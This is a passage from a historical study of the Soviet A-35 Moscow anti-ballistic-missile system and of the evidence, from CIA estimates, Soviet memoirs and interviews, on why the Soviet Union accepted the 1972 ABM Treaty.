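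Decoys were a problem because the Galosh intercepted its targets at high altitude, before the atmosphere could separate decoys from warheads. The American Sprint accelerated fast enough to wait for this separation, but the Galosh did not. The Soviets had apparently chosen high interception early on. *Preliminary Comments on an Article from the TOP SECRET Version* (1962), a CIA memorandum on a secret issue of *Military Thought*, notes a Soviet preference for intercepting above 130,000 feet (about 40 kilometers). The CIA guessed that this was to protect the ground if the incoming warhead exploded.

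The last weakness was that a large number of targets could overwhelm the system. An attacker could present more objects at once than the radars could handle (*saturation*) or make the defender run out of interceptors (*exhaustion*). The United States made both easier in 1970, when it began deploying Minuteman III, a missile with three separately aimed warheads.

One way to defeat the defense is to use up its interceptors. If all 64 launchers are in service and the defender fires one interceptor at each warhead and never misses, an attacker with single-warhead missiles needs 65 of them to get one warhead through. With three warheads on each missile, he needs only 22, which carry 66 warheads, so two get through. Real interceptors fail, so a careful defender would fire two at each warhead. He could then engage only 32 warheads, and 11 three-warhead missiles would be enough to get one through.

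A defender with time can do better by firing once, checking the result and firing again only after a miss. American analysts assumed this method in a late 1972 estimate, available as the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Defenses*, and concluded that the system could probably deal with about 45 targets, including decoys. That is about 1.4 interceptors per target, which is what a defender would need if roughly four in ten first shots missed and he fired once more after each miss. Fifteen missiles with three warheads each would use up this capacity, and the system could not intercept the warheads of a sixteenth.

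Even fewer missiles might saturate the system. If each complex could follow two objects at a time, as the pairs in the 1959 requirement suggest, eight complexes could follow 16. Six missiles with three warheads each, arriving together, would exceed that limit with 18 warheads, not counting any decoys or rocket bodies.

| Assumption about the defense | Objects it can engage | Three-warhead missiles needed to exceed that |
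|---|---|---|
| One interceptor per warhead, and none fails | 64 | 22 |
| Two interceptors per warhead | 32 | 11 |
| A second interceptor only after a miss (American estimate, 1972) | about 45 | 16 |
| The same, with three convincing decoys on each missile | about 45 | 8 |
| All objects arrive together, and each complex follows two | 16 | 6 |

Reloading would not have helped much. In 1967 the Americans thought it would take about half an hour, and by 1972 they saw no provision for doing it quickly.

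Even the largest number in the table is about a fifth of the Minuteman force that American planners had already targeted at Soviet missile defenses in 1968. In *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study (1969)*, prepared for an American committee, Colonel Wood argued that there was little need for more intelligence on the Soviet ABM system because the United States had already built or planned enough to overwhelm a far larger one.

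### What Soviet engineers and officials knew before 1972

Soviet experts had doubts before the program began. In 1953 seven marshals asked the party leadership for a defense against ballistic missiles. Ostapenko, who took the minutes when a scientific council discussed the request, recalls that Alexander Mints and Alexander Raspletin, two leading designers, thought it could not be done. Kisunko brought calculations suggesting that it could. Military Review's *On March 4, 1961, the first anti-missile defense system* retells an anecdote of Kisunko's in which the engineer Fyodor Lukin advised starting the work but promising nothing. If missile defense failed, Lukin said, they would still have a good technical base for better antiaircraft systems. The story is secondhand, but it suggests one way an ABM program could begin without much confidence that it would work.

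By 1961 the engineers had also used System A to test three kinds of countermeasures meant for Soviet missiles, including a decoy called Kaktus and a jammer called Krot. So before construction of Moscow's defense began, its designers were already helping to find ways through a defense of the same general kind. But the A-35 followed a 1959 requirement that, according to Ostapenko, was written without foreseeing multiple warheads or countermeasures.

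The Soviets then cut the system twice, according to the CIA memorandum *Recent Developments in the Moscow ABM System* (June 1968), available from the State Department. Early evidence pointed to 128 launchers in four quadrants around the city. In early 1964 builders abandoned the southeastern quadrant, which reduced the total to 96. By mid-1968 they had apparently stopped work on two groups of launchers in the northeast and two in the southwest, leaving 64. The northwestern quadrant, which faced incoming American ICBMs, kept all of its launchers.

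The CIA did not yet treat the cuts as an admission of failure. Its analysts thought the reduction changed little, because even 128 launchers could not have coped with a determined attack. They suggested that Moscow might be pausing until it could deal with decoys and multiple warheads, and that meanwhile, without giving anything up, it could use arms talks to find out how committed Washington was to its planned improvements.

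In an August 1970 memorandum that Burr reproduces, American analysts wrote that the Soviets had probably scaled back the defense of Moscow because of their "recognition that the system could be defeated by a determined attack", through either saturation or exhaustion. This judgment is valuable because the analysts made it 21 months before the treaty was signed, so they were not inferring Soviet motives from the signing. But it is still an American inference, and censors removed so much from the released copy that its basis is hard to judge.

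The Soviets evidently intended a larger system and cut it back while building it. O'Connor identifies four further sites where construction started and stopped, and two of them appear to contain parts of the tracking radars. These sites make it less likely that Moscow had merely settled on the number of interceptors it needed, although Ostapenko mentions no reduction in launchers and 64 interceptors would provide four for each of the 16 objects in the original requirement. Cost may have played a part in the cuts. In an October 1968 estimate, available as the State Department's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), American agencies judged that competition for resources within the Soviet military was likely to intensify.

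### The quarrel over Kisunko's system

Ostapenko describes a program that had powerful enemies from the start. In 1962, he says, the minister responsible for the radio industry told Lukin, who was chairing a commission on missile defense, to have the commission condemn the A-35. Lukin refused and had to leave the ministry. A rival project, Taran, which would have used modified ICBMs with ten-megaton charges as interceptors, stopped the A-35's funding for two years. Avrora, a plan for a national defense, took up another year and a half of the designers' time. The government canceled Taran in 1964 and Avrora in 1967, without building either.

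Early in 1970 the ministry moved most of Kisunko's design bureau to a new organization under Anatoly Basistov, which began work on a competing system, the A-135. With the small staff he had left, Kisunko had to finish testing the A-35, hand it over and modernize it. The A-35's test version at Sary Shagan had failed in its first attempt against a warhead, early in 1968, and did not pass its official trials until June 1970, during the second round of the arms talks.

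Kisunko proposed to fix the A-35's main weakness in two steps. He would first change its tracking methods so that it could handle a warhead surrounded by other objects, then add three complexes of a new type, based on a test model called Argun. Its radar would track up to 100 objects, and it could guide 24 interceptors at once. According to Ostapenko, most of the Argun equipment was in place by the end of 1971, but the ministry then stopped paying for the computer and interceptor that Argun needed. With the older computer, it could track only 13 objects.

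Ostapenko's account is partisan. He calls the destruction of this work a crime against the state and blames officials by name. An official who opposed Kisunko might say that the ministry was right to stop spending on a system that American missiles had already made obsolete. But Ostapenko concedes, against his own side's interest, that the A-35, as the military had ordered it, could not deal with multiple warheads and countermeasures. Kisunko wanted to modify the system and his opponents wanted to replace it, and both plans made sense only if the existing system was inadequate.

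Ostapenko's interview is better evidence of Soviet awareness than anything the CIA could see from outside, although he gave it about thirty years later and is vague about when senior officials drew the conclusion. *Air Recognition's Moscow missile defense undergoes upgrade*, citing the Russian outlet Gazeta.ru, reports that around 1970 Soviet designers judged an effective defense against a massive strike unrealistic and turned to defending against single or accidental launches. This late trade-press report would carry little weight alone, but it agrees with O'Connor, who says that work on the A-135 began in 1968 to protect Moscow from a limited attack.

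This evidence makes it very likely that Soviet engineers and the officials who supervised them knew by 1970 that the A-35 could not stop a large American attack. The Politburo had probably heard this too, since it was being asked to pay for a successor. Records of its deliberations would settle whether it had, and evidence from the designers cannot substitute for them.

### What later assessments add

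In an estimate written in late 1972, after the treaty was signed, American analysts called Soviet defenses against missiles "negligible" and said that by agreeing to the treaty Moscow had in effect recognized how far defense lagged behind offense. They inferred Soviet beliefs from the treaty, so their judgment isn't independent evidence of why Moscow signed it.

In December 1974 a new minister proposed abandoning the A-35's modernization, and Kisunko appealed to Brezhnev. A June 1975 decree let the work continue but reduced the task to intercepting one missile whose warhead was accompanied by other objects. Soon afterward the ministry removed Kisunko from missile defense. With the decree, the Soviet leadership formally accepted a very modest goal just over three years after signing the treaty.

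The upgraded system, the A-35M, went on duty in the late 1970s. According to a Soviet memorandum of 1985, it could intercept "a single ballistic missile from some directions", and up to six Pershing II missiles fired from West Germany. The single missile is not directly comparable with the eight in the 1959 requirement, because it was a modern missile and the eight were simple ones without decoys. The memorandum does not establish what Brezhnev knew in 1972, but it confirms that American analysts had not underestimated the system out of national pride, and that years of improvement had still not produced a defense against a serious attack.

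### Why Moscow kept it

Robert McNamara later asked in *Long Road to Reykjavik*, "Why would anyone put a system around one city and nowhere else?" In the mid-1960s, he and his colleagues had assumed that the Soviets would extend the Moscow system across the country. Looking back, he called that assumption reasonable but perhaps incorrect.

The system may have been useful against a small attack, even if it could not stop hundreds of warheads. According to the American estimate of 1972, it might stop an accidental or unauthorized launch, or a few missiles from a third country. China was the obvious candidate, and its early missiles were unlikely to carry sophisticated decoys.

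In a footnote to the 1967 estimate, Rear Admiral E. B. Fluckey, the head of American naval intelligence, suggested that the A-35 could also give Soviet leaders time to order retaliation. They might have only about ten minutes' warning of an American strike. If the A-35 kept Moscow intact for a while, they could assess the damage before responding, and might have as much as a day before fallout from other targets arrived. For this purpose, defending Moscow alone would make sense and a national defense would be unnecessary. The leaders would still be relying on retaliation, so a Soviet official could have supported the Moscow system while accepting mutual deterrence. But the Americans would surely have aimed far more than six or 22 missiles at Moscow, so the A-35 probably could not have gained the leaders much time.

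The system may have survived mainly because it already existed. American analysts noted that the Soviets tended to deploy defenses early, with whatever technology they had, and improve them afterward. In *Missile defense in Russia* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, argues more broadly that past Soviet missile defenses owed more to available technology and resources than to any specific strategic need. Ostapenko's account of competing bureaus supports this view. By 1972 thousands of people had careers in missile defense, and closing the A-35 would have meant admitting that more than a decade of work had been wasted.

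### What the weakness proves about motive

In his dissertation, *Противоракетная оборона как фактор стратегических взаимоотношений СССР/России и США в 1945-2003 гг* (2004), Podvig argues that funded weapons decisions are the most reliable guide to Soviet intentions, because declared policy rarely reflected them. By this standard, the decision to halve the Moscow system is a much better guide than the marshals' public boasts. But a decision to stop building can have several causes. This one is good evidence that the responsible institutions no longer thought the design worth its cost, but it reveals little about what they thought an effective defense would do to the arms race.

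The A-35's weakness meant that Moscow gave up little by signing the treaty. Article III allowed 100 launchers around the capital, and the Soviets had at most 64, so they did not have to dismantle any and could add at least 36.

The system's weakness alone cannot explain why the Soviet Union signed the treaty, however. By 1968 the Soviet government had already cut its plans in half without asking for anything in return, and it could have cut further or stopped building without a treaty. Soviet leaders must also have valued the limit on American defenses, or the wider political benefits of an agreement.

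Why the Soviets valued the limit depends partly on what they learned from their own failure, and their engineers could draw two different lessons from the A-35's defects. Blackout and exhaustion also threatened Safeguard, so an engineer might conclude from them that no system would work and go on to accept McNamara's argument against building one. But the slow interceptor and the small number of targets each complex could track were failings of Soviet technology, which the Americans had gone a long way toward overcoming. Engineers who focused on those problems would have reason to fear that the American system might succeed where their own had not.

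The second lesson fits the competitive view better, and the quarrel over Argun suggests that Kisunko's group, at least, thought better radars and computers could solve much of the problem. But the A-35 doesn't show which lesson the Politburo drew. Before 1972 Soviet leaders never had a missile defense that worked well enough for giving it up to be a real sacrifice, so the A-35's failure doesn't show whether they would have wanted the limit if the system had worked.

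## What Soviet archives and memoirs opened after 1991 say about motives

After the Soviet Union broke up, some of its former diplomats, officers and weapons specialists explained how Moscow had dealt with missile defense. Their testimony changes the chronology, because it shows that the Foreign Ministry was pressing for a policy on ABM limits by early 1966, well before the United States decided to deploy any missile defenses. It is less conclusive about motive, because the witnesses give different reasons, most were recalling events from decades earlier, and those who explain the most did not make the decisions.

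### Who decided

The Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party, made the final decisions on arms control. A ministry that wanted a decision sent the party's Central Committee a short note with a draft decree, and other agencies then argued over the proposal.

In 1969, the year SALT opened, the Politburo created a commission, known as the Big Five, to supervise the negotiations. An interagency working group called "the Five" did its staff work. *The Big Five* (1995), by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolai Detinov, was the first inside account of both. Detinov was a lieutenant general, and Savel'yev was vice president of an independent security institute in Moscow when the book appeared. Both men took part in arms-control decisions from 1969 until the Soviet Union dissolved. They relied mainly on their own experience, so the book is closer to testimony than to archival history.

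Writers use the name "Big Five" loosely. *The General Staff's Throw-Weight* (2024), a study by the American research organization CNA, applies it to the senior decision-making bodies. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, lists five men: Brezhnev, Gromyko, the KGB chairman Yuri Andropov, Leonid Smirnov of the Military-Industrial Commission, and Dmitri Ustinov. That list probably describes the years after 1976, when Ustinov was defense minister, since nobody else on it represented the armed forces. During the first SALT talks, Marshal Andrei Grechko was defense minister and Ustinov supervised the defense industry for the party.

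John Hines, a former American army officer and Soviet specialist, interviewed retired Soviet officials between about 1989 and 1994. He concluded that the General Staff had much less influence over weapons programs than Americans had assumed, and that the heads of the defense industry had much more. In one of his examples, Soviet analysts in the early 1970s modeled a war in Europe and found that even if the armies used only 2 percent of the available nuclear weapons, all operations would stop for two days. The General Staff accepted the findings, which weakened the case for new nuclear weapons in the region, but the Central Committee rejected them and ordered the weapons anyway.

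Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the interviews, was not convinced that industry had this much power over the size of Soviet forces. If Hines was right that it did, industry's interests help explain why the treaty was approved. The same industry built interceptors and offensive missiles. A limit on interceptors hurt some design bureaus but left the missile builders free to continue, so industry leaders could accept it more easily than a limit on missiles. This is an inference, since no witness Hines quotes makes the argument.

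Brezhnev's role is also disputed. Hines's witnesses said that his health began to fail in the early 1970s and that he did almost nothing after a stroke in January 1976. The 1972 diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a deputy head of the Central Committee's International Department, gives a different impression. According to Melyakova and Savranskaya (2012), who translated and edited it, Brezhnev was clearly in charge of Politburo sessions that year and prepared seriously for Nixon's visit. The diary is the better guide to 1972 because Chernyaev attended Politburo meetings and wrote at the time, while Hines's witnesses were looking back over two decades. Brezhnev was probably not a figurehead when he signed the treaty, so what his advisers had told him about missile defense matters.

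### The Foreign Ministry's note

Roland Timerbaev, a career diplomat who worked on arms control, gives the most detailed Soviet account of how the idea of limiting missile defenses entered the government. He published his memoirs in 2007, and *On Libya Antimissile defense* (2023) reproduces the relevant part.

Timerbaev gives the credit to his superior, Kirill Novikov, who headed the ministry's division for international organizations from 1964. Novikov believed it was virtually impossible to build an effective defense of the whole country, or even a more limited one. He also thought trying would only provoke the other side into building more offensive weapons to overcome the defense, so the Soviet Union would spend billions of rubles for nothing. As Timerbaev remembers it, the leadership took the "naively simple" view that defense was good and offense was evil.

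From early 1964, American officials had been suggesting to Soviet diplomats and scientists that both countries renounce ABM systems. Novikov told Timerbaev to keep a file of these approaches. In late 1965 or early 1966, when the file was thick enough, Novikov left for a vacation and asked Timerbaev to take the matter to Foreign Minister Gromyko. Gromyko grasped the point at once and ordered a note asking the Politburo to have the responsible agencies study the problem and work out a position. Timerbaev brought it to him almost the next day. Gromyko crossed out the agencies' three-month deadline and signed the note.

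The note caused an uproar, but on 18 March 1966 Moscow still instructed Ambassador Dobrynin to sound out the Americans about limiting ABM systems together with offensive weapons. He spoke to William Foster, the head of the American arms-control agency, who had little enthusiasm for combining the two.

If Timerbaev is right about the sequence, Moscow was exploring a limit on missile defenses eighteen months before McNamara announced Sentinel. In that case, the prospect of a deployed American system can't have started Soviet interest, although the Soviets already knew that the Americans were developing Nike-X. The date also supports Adler's account of how American ideas reached Moscow. The American argument had no visible effect on Soviet policy in those years, but it had apparently led the Foreign Ministry to open a file, write a note and send an instruction to the ambassador.

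Novikov's reasoning is also closer to McNamara's than anything the Soviet officers wrote. General Zemskov worried about defenses in the hands of the imperialists, while Novikov objected to his own country's defense because he thought it would make the Americans add missiles. That is the arms-race half of the shared doctrine as defined here, and Novikov got his government to act.

But Timerbaev was writing some forty years later about a teacher he admired, and he had spent his career in arms control. He also makes mistakes. He writes that the Moscow system was futile because the Americans already had missiles with MIRVs, which they did not deploy until 1970, and that the United States never built Safeguard, though the site near Grand Forks was part of it. He may have attributed to Novikov arguments that became common only later. Gromyko's reasons are even less certain, because Timerbaev does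 not report what the minister saw as the essence of the problem.

Dobrynin's instructions were also only to make soundings. Kosygin still rejected the American argument in London and at Glassboro the following year. Timerbaev writes that the leadership continued to oppose limits "in public", which suggests that Kosygin may have been keeping to an official line while the government decided. But he may simply have disagreed with the Foreign Ministry. Soviet participants at a 1994 conference recalled that Kosygin categorically forbade even discussing a preemptive strike (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). He could well have found it strange, then, to hear that Soviet interceptors would make others fear a Soviet first strike.

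### The American argument as Soviet diplomats remembered it

Dobrynin's memoirs, published in 1995, describe the first of the approaches that Timerbaev filed, in a passage that Nazarkin quotes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. Over lunch on 16 January 1964, Foster told Dobrynin that both countries could renounce a major ABM system, which he estimated would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Foster's argument in this passage is about money. Thirty years later, Dobrynin had no need to hide an argument about first strikes or arms races, so if Foster made one, it was not what Dobrynin remembered.

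Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation at later talks on strategic arms from 1989, adds that "in the long run, American reasons reached Soviet leaders". This is the plainest Soviet statement that Moscow was persuaded, but it is hard to use as evidence because he does not specify the reasons, and the only one he has just mentioned is the price. Nazarkin had no part in the decisions of 1972 and wrote about half a century after Foster's lunch. It had also once been his job to repeat to American audiences that the treaty was an "icon" for Moscow. A diplomat with that history would naturally prefer to think that the treaty rested on a common understanding.

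Nazarkin also quotes a second explanation by Timerbaev. Timerbaev says that when the talks began, the Americans mainly wanted to limit missile defenses and the Soviets mainly wanted to limit offensive weapons. He finds this understandable because the Soviet Union was making progress in missile defense, while the United States had a huge advantage in offensive weapons. Here he describes Soviet missile defense as an asset that Moscow was reluctant to give up, although in his memoirs he describes it as futile.

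The second version fits 1966 and 1967 better than it fits SALT, where Moscow came to want a treaty on ABM systems alone. In those earlier years, each government was trying to limit the weapons in which the other seemed stronger, and the Foreign Ministry may have won permission for its soundings only because the package included American missiles.

### What the scientists advised

Two senior scientists could advise the Soviet leadership on whether missile defense could work, and at least at first they disagreed.

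Aleksandr Shchukin chaired the scientific and technical council of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the weapons industries. Timerbaev calls him one of the main ideologists of the Soviet ABM system. After Gromyko's note went out, Shchukin summoned the much younger Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and lectured him, somewhat sarcastically, on how anyone could forbid defense. Kosygin later made the same moral objection to McNamara. Timerbaev doesn't recall Shchukin claiming that the Moscow system would stop an American attack, which is surprising if Shchukin, the leading technical adviser on the subject, thought it would.

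Shchukin later sat on the Soviet delegation at SALT, but this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind. The government may have sent him because he knew the technology, or because the industry wanted somebody there to protect its interests.

Burr and Savranskaya report, citing an interview with Colonel General Igor Illarionov, that Brezhnev came to rely heavily on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, for guidance on strategic policy. Keldysh opposed large investments in missile defense and supported arms control and ICBMs better able to survive an attack.

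Illarionov's account is the most important testimony about advice to Brezhnev himself, and he is a fairly good source. He was an assistant to Ustinov, whose industries would have received the money for missile defense, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of an outside scientist who wanted to spend less on it. The combination of policies is also suggestive, because protecting retaliatory missiles and doing without interceptors is roughly what American stability theorists recommended.

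But Keldysh could have reached the same position by asking which spending bought the most security. Hardening silos protects missiles whether or not interceptors feed an arms race. The testimony also doesn't establish whether he objected to missile defense because it would fail, because it was expensive, or because the Americans would react to it. He objected to "major investments", which is compatible with keeping a small system around Moscow and continuing research. It is unclear when Brezhnev began to rely on him, and if Keldysh's influence grew only in the mid-1970s, it can't explain a treaty signed in 1972.

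### Money for new missiles

In his best-known remark about the ABM Treaty, as Payne reports it, Detinov said that it freed the Soviet Union to concentrate its resources on its next generation of MIRVed ICBMs. Detinov was well placed to know, since he had taken part in the process since 1969 and handled the military and technical side of the talks on space and missile defense at the end of the Cold War.

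However, the remark reaches American readers through Payne, an advocate, who gave neither its date nor Detinov's exact words. Detinov may also have had a reason to describe the treaty this way, since a general who had spent two decades on arms control would want fellow officers to see the treaty as a good bargain rather than a concession.

Even if Payne summarizes him correctly, Detinov was describing an effect of the treaty, and governments often find uses for money after a treaty has saved it. The savings were a motive only if someone in Moscow recommended the limit before May 1972 partly because it would release funds for missiles. That is quite plausible, since the missiles were already in development by then and their builders needed money. Such a motive would conflict with the treaty's preamble, since officials who planned to spend the savings on MIRVs can hardly have expected the treaty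 to curb the race in offensive arms.

Hines's findings weaken the claim a little. His witnesses complained that industry delivered more weapons than the armed services requested, and that design bureaus built several missiles for the same task. If the missile builders dominated Soviet weapons policy as thoroughly as these witnesses said, they would probably have got their new ICBMs with or without the treaty, because they didn't need to wait for cuts elsewhere. The treaty may have made the new missiles easier to pay for without determining whether the Soviet Union would build them.

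Hines also found that Soviet missile production responded rather little to American actions, because its main causes were inside the Soviet system. This fits poorly with McNamara's idea of action and reaction, but it doesn't show that Soviet officials disbelieved the doctrine. They could think that the Americans would react even if Soviet production did not. Novikov's argument, for example, came from a worry about how Washington would respond to a Soviet defense.

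### What the officers believed about nuclear war

The officers and designers interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) said far more about nuclear war than about the ABM Treaty. Hines and his coauthors are frank about the weaknesses of the record. Many subjects disliked tape recorders, especially in the first years, when some were not yet convinced that the Cold War was over, so some records are transcripts and others are summaries that the interviewer wrote afterwards from notes or memory. The team tried to question each man alone, but sometimes a colleague who had arranged the meeting sat in. The subjects also knew that their side had lost, which gave a retired general good reason to claim that he had always been sober about nuclear war.

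With those reservations, there is strong evidence that Soviet leaders recognized their vulnerability. A 1968 Defense Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 command exercise, Kremlin leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, about a third of the population, and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. McNamara had expected 400 American weapons to kill a similar share of the population. A general who was present remembered that Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button as part of the exercise, and that he asked Grechko whether this was definitely only an exercise.

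In December 1992, Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff, described the same change of mind. Planners had once thought that the Soviet Union would survive an equal nuclear exchange because it had more territory and less concentrated industry and population. By the 1970s, he said, they had concluded that there was "no chance in hell that we would survive". Danilevich was the witness Hines trusted most, and his account contradicts Richard Pipes's claim that the Soviet military believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, at least as a description of what the General Staff expected.

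These officers did not necessarily like being vulnerable. Almost all of Hines's subjects said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike, and they did not regard the nuclear balance as stable even when the Soviet Union had more ICBMs. They also described deterrence as something to impose on the Americans, who must never feel so secure that they could "exercise their will in Europe with impunity". On this view, Moscow had a clear reason to oppose Safeguard, since a working American defense would provide that sense of security. It had no reason to limit its own defense, except in exchange for stopping the American one.

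Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of the main Soviet institute for missile research, suggested another reason to fear an American defense. He told Hines in September 1993 that the best-informed military and civilian leaders doubted that Soviet forces could respond effectively, if at all, after an American attack. These leaders distrusted the communications and launch systems as well as the missiles. Danilevich said that in the 1960s Soviet missiles took five or six hours to fuel and prepare, which made it nearly impossible to retaliate with them.

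A country that could launch so few missiles after a first strike has reason to fear even a mediocre defense. Surikov did not draw this connection, and Hines's summary of their conversation doesn't mention missile defense. Surikov also took his senior post in 1976, though he had worked on missiles for much longer. His doubts make the competitive explanation more plausible but are not direct evidence for it.

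### Equality and détente

Some historians who have worked with Soviet sources think Moscow wanted the United States to treat it as an equal, and that a treaty with the same limits for both sides was a public sign of this. They emphasize this motive, which is separate from any theory of stability or calculation about weapons.

Tigay compared the records of Soviet-American contacts that the State Department and the Russian Foreign Ministry published jointly in 2007 with *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. He found that Soviet officials repeatedly raised dissent within the United States, the peaceful character of Leninist foreign policy, and the need for an equal treaty in private. The newspapers repeated these themes, and after the signing they celebrated the treaty's equality above all. Tigay takes the ideological language in the private talks as evidence that ideology influenced Soviet policy.

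That conclusion is too strong. A diplomat who repeats *Pravda*'s phrases to an American official may believe them, or he may be following a script. Records of conversations with the other side, even those from the Foreign Ministry's own files, show how officials presented their position rather than how they arrived at it. The emphasis on equality is more convincing because it matches Moscow's refusal to let the Americans have more sites than the Soviets. Nicolai Petro, one of the historians Tigay surveys, argued in 1997 that the arms talks served both to head off a race in missile defenses and to win Moscow recognition as an equal.

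Tigay also quotes Victor Gobarev, a historian of the early Soviet program, who writes that lobbying by the marshals, backed by leading figures in the defense industry and later by most of the Politburo, "carried the day for missile defense". So most of the leadership had once favored missile defense, and some of them later either changed their minds or gave way. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov's 1996 study of the Soviet leadership, which uses memoirs and archival documents, ends in 1962, too early to explain how this happened.

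Chernyaev's diary suggests how much the wider relationship mattered in May 1972. After the summit he was allowed to read all the transcripts because he had to draft a speech for Brezhnev on Soviet-American relations. He was impressed by how little ideology they contained, and wrote that the two countries had crossed "the great Rubicon of world history" and begun an era of convergence. Brezhnev received Nixon while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, which shows how much he was prepared to overlook for the summit.

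Chernyaev was an enthusiast, and his regular work concerned foreign communist parties rather than weapons. His reaction is better evidence of the mood among Brezhnev's advisers than of the reasons for limiting interceptors. But it fits Cameron's argument that both governments wanted a calmer rivalry. A leader with that aim would have wanted some agreement to sign in 1972, and he might have chosen ABM systems because the Soviet Union gave up so little by limiting them.

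### How the motives compare

The table sorts the testimony by the three meanings of accepting vulnerability and by the three material reasons critics of the treaty usually give: the weakness of the Moscow system, the American lead in the technology, and cost.

| Witness and post | Date of testimony | What the witness reports | Meaning of acceptance | Material reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timerbaev, Foreign Ministry | 2007 | Novikov thought a defense would fail, waste money and provoke the Americans | Preference, with the arms-race half of the shared doctrine | Weak defense, cost |
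| Dobrynin, ambassador in Washington | 1995 | Foster argued in 1964 that both sides could avoid a large expense | None stated | Cost, as an American argument |
| Nazarkin, later negotiator | About 50 years after the first approach | American reasons eventually reached Soviet leaders | Preference, perhaps shared doctrine | Unspecified |
| Illarionov, assistant to Ustinov | About 1989–94 | Keldysh opposed large ABM spending and favored survivable ICBMs | Preference | Probably cost |
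| Detinov, arms-control official | Undated, reported by Payne in 2021 | The treaty freed resources for MIRVed ICBMs | Preference | Cost |
| Danilevich, General Staff | 1992 | The Soviet Union would not have survived a nuclear war | Recognition | None |
| Surikov, missile research | 1993 | Soviet forces might have been unable to retaliate | Recognition of weakness, not of mutual vulnerability | None |

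None of these witnesses presents vulnerability as desirable. Cost is the material reason they give most often, though only Timerbaev and Detinov connect it directly with Soviet thinking about a limit.

More surprisingly, none of the witnesses mentions the American lead in missile-defense technology, which Colin Gray put at the center of his explanation. Timerbaev stresses that the Soviets intercepted a missile first, and when he mentions American superiority he means offensive weapons. This omission is only weak evidence against Gray, because the witnesses are few, none of them designed interceptors, and proud officials may prefer to forget that they were behind. But Gray's version of the competitive view still depends on what Americans inferred from the hardware, while the version based on cost has some support from Soviet sources.

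The testimony also suggests that Soviet officials had no single motive. A diplomat feared provoking the Americans, and the president of the Academy of Sciences preferred to spend the money on missiles that could survive an attack. The General Staff wanted the United States to stay vulnerable. All of them could support the same limit, much as Gerard Smith and Melvin Laird both supported it in Washington for different reasons.

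### The papers that could settle it

Researchers can read some internal Soviet documents on missile defense. The papers of Vitaly Kataev, an official in the Central Committee's defense-industry department, include an estimate of the Moscow system's performance, which *Very modest expectations* (2012) reproduces. But the estimate does not show why the leadership agreed to limit such systems, and memoirs and interviews are a poor substitute for a record of its reasons.

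The earliest paper of interest is the note Gromyko signed in the winter of 1965–66, which Timerbaev describes but does not reproduce. Its text would show whether the Foreign Ministry warned the Politburo about an arms race at the time, or whether Timerbaev added that argument later. The replies from the Defense Ministry and the Military-Industrial Commission would show what objections Shchukin and his colleagues raised, and perhaps how well they expected their own system to work.

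For the treaty itself, the decisive records would be the Politburo's minutes and the commission's papers on the Soviet decisions to accept the capital-only limit in 1970 and to propose a ban on nationwide defense in November 1971. A paper recommending the ban even if Soviet interceptors improved would be strong evidence of a shared doctrine. One recommending it because the Americans would otherwise expand Safeguard, or because the missile builders needed the money, would support the competitive view. Keldysh's written advice from those years would show whether he objected to the cost of missile defense or to its consequences.

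Semenov's published diaries could also help show Soviet motives. When he told the Americans in Helsinki that missile defenses were destabilizing, he had something to gain by saying so. The same argument would be much stronger evidence if he made it in a private entry, or recorded hearing it from Brezhnev or Gromyko before he left Moscow. The memoirs of Georgy Kornienko, a senior Foreign Ministry official, could add to this evidence, though like Timerbaev he wrote with hindsight.

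Even the Politburo's papers would need careful reading. Timerbaev recalls that in the late 1970s Gromyko received a note proposing that the Soviet Union build a complete nuclear fuel cycle for Libya. Ustinov, Andropov, Smirnov and the head of the state planning agency had already signed it. The Foreign Ministry had serious objections, but Gromyko signed anyway, and his staff spent a long time composing a reservation of a few words to print under his signature. A historian who found only the decree would conclude that the Soviet leadership had been unanimous.

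## What Soviet missile-defense work after 1972 reveals about commitment

During the nineteen years the Soviet Union was bound by the ABM Treaty, its leaders repeatedly had to decide which missile defenses to build and which to forgo. These decisions are better evidence of commitment than speeches, but a government can keep to a limit, or test it, for several reasons.

Soviet missile-defense work after 1972 falls into four classes. The treaty permitted two of them, the deployment of up to 100 interceptors around Moscow and research that stopped short of developing or testing banned types such as mobile or space-based systems. The third looked like preparation to leave the treaty, because it concerned defenses that Moscow could deploy only by withdrawing or cheating. The fourth consists of one large radar, which violated the treaty. Research and preparation are hard to tell apart because the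 same designs can serve both, and the difference depends on what the government intends to do with them.

### Moscow's new system and its planned successors

The A-135, which replaced the old defense of Moscow, corrected some of that system's worst faults. The CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982), a National Intelligence Estimate, predicted that it would have two kinds of interceptor, one for targets above the atmosphere and a fast short-range one for warheads that got through. A large new radar at Pushkino, north of the city, would cover all directions. The analysts thought Moscow would deploy all 100 permitted launchers.

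Soviet officials expected little of the A-135. According to a 1985 memorandum in Vitaly Kataev's papers, it should protect Moscow from one or two modern ICBMs, or up to 35 Pershing II missiles fired from Europe. "One missile" here probably meant a single warhead with its decoys. Tests of the prototype went badly in 1987, and the defense ministry sent the system back to its makers. That year's treaty on intermediate-range missiles also removed the Pershing II, against which the A-135 had looked most useful. The military accepted the system in December 1989, but only for "experimental service", according to Podvig (2013), who reconstructed these programs from Kataev's papers.

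Building the A-135 fits either explanation of the treaty. A government that disliked being vulnerable would build the defense the treaty allowed. One that feared an arms race could also build it, because a defense against one or two missiles gave the Americans little reason to build more.

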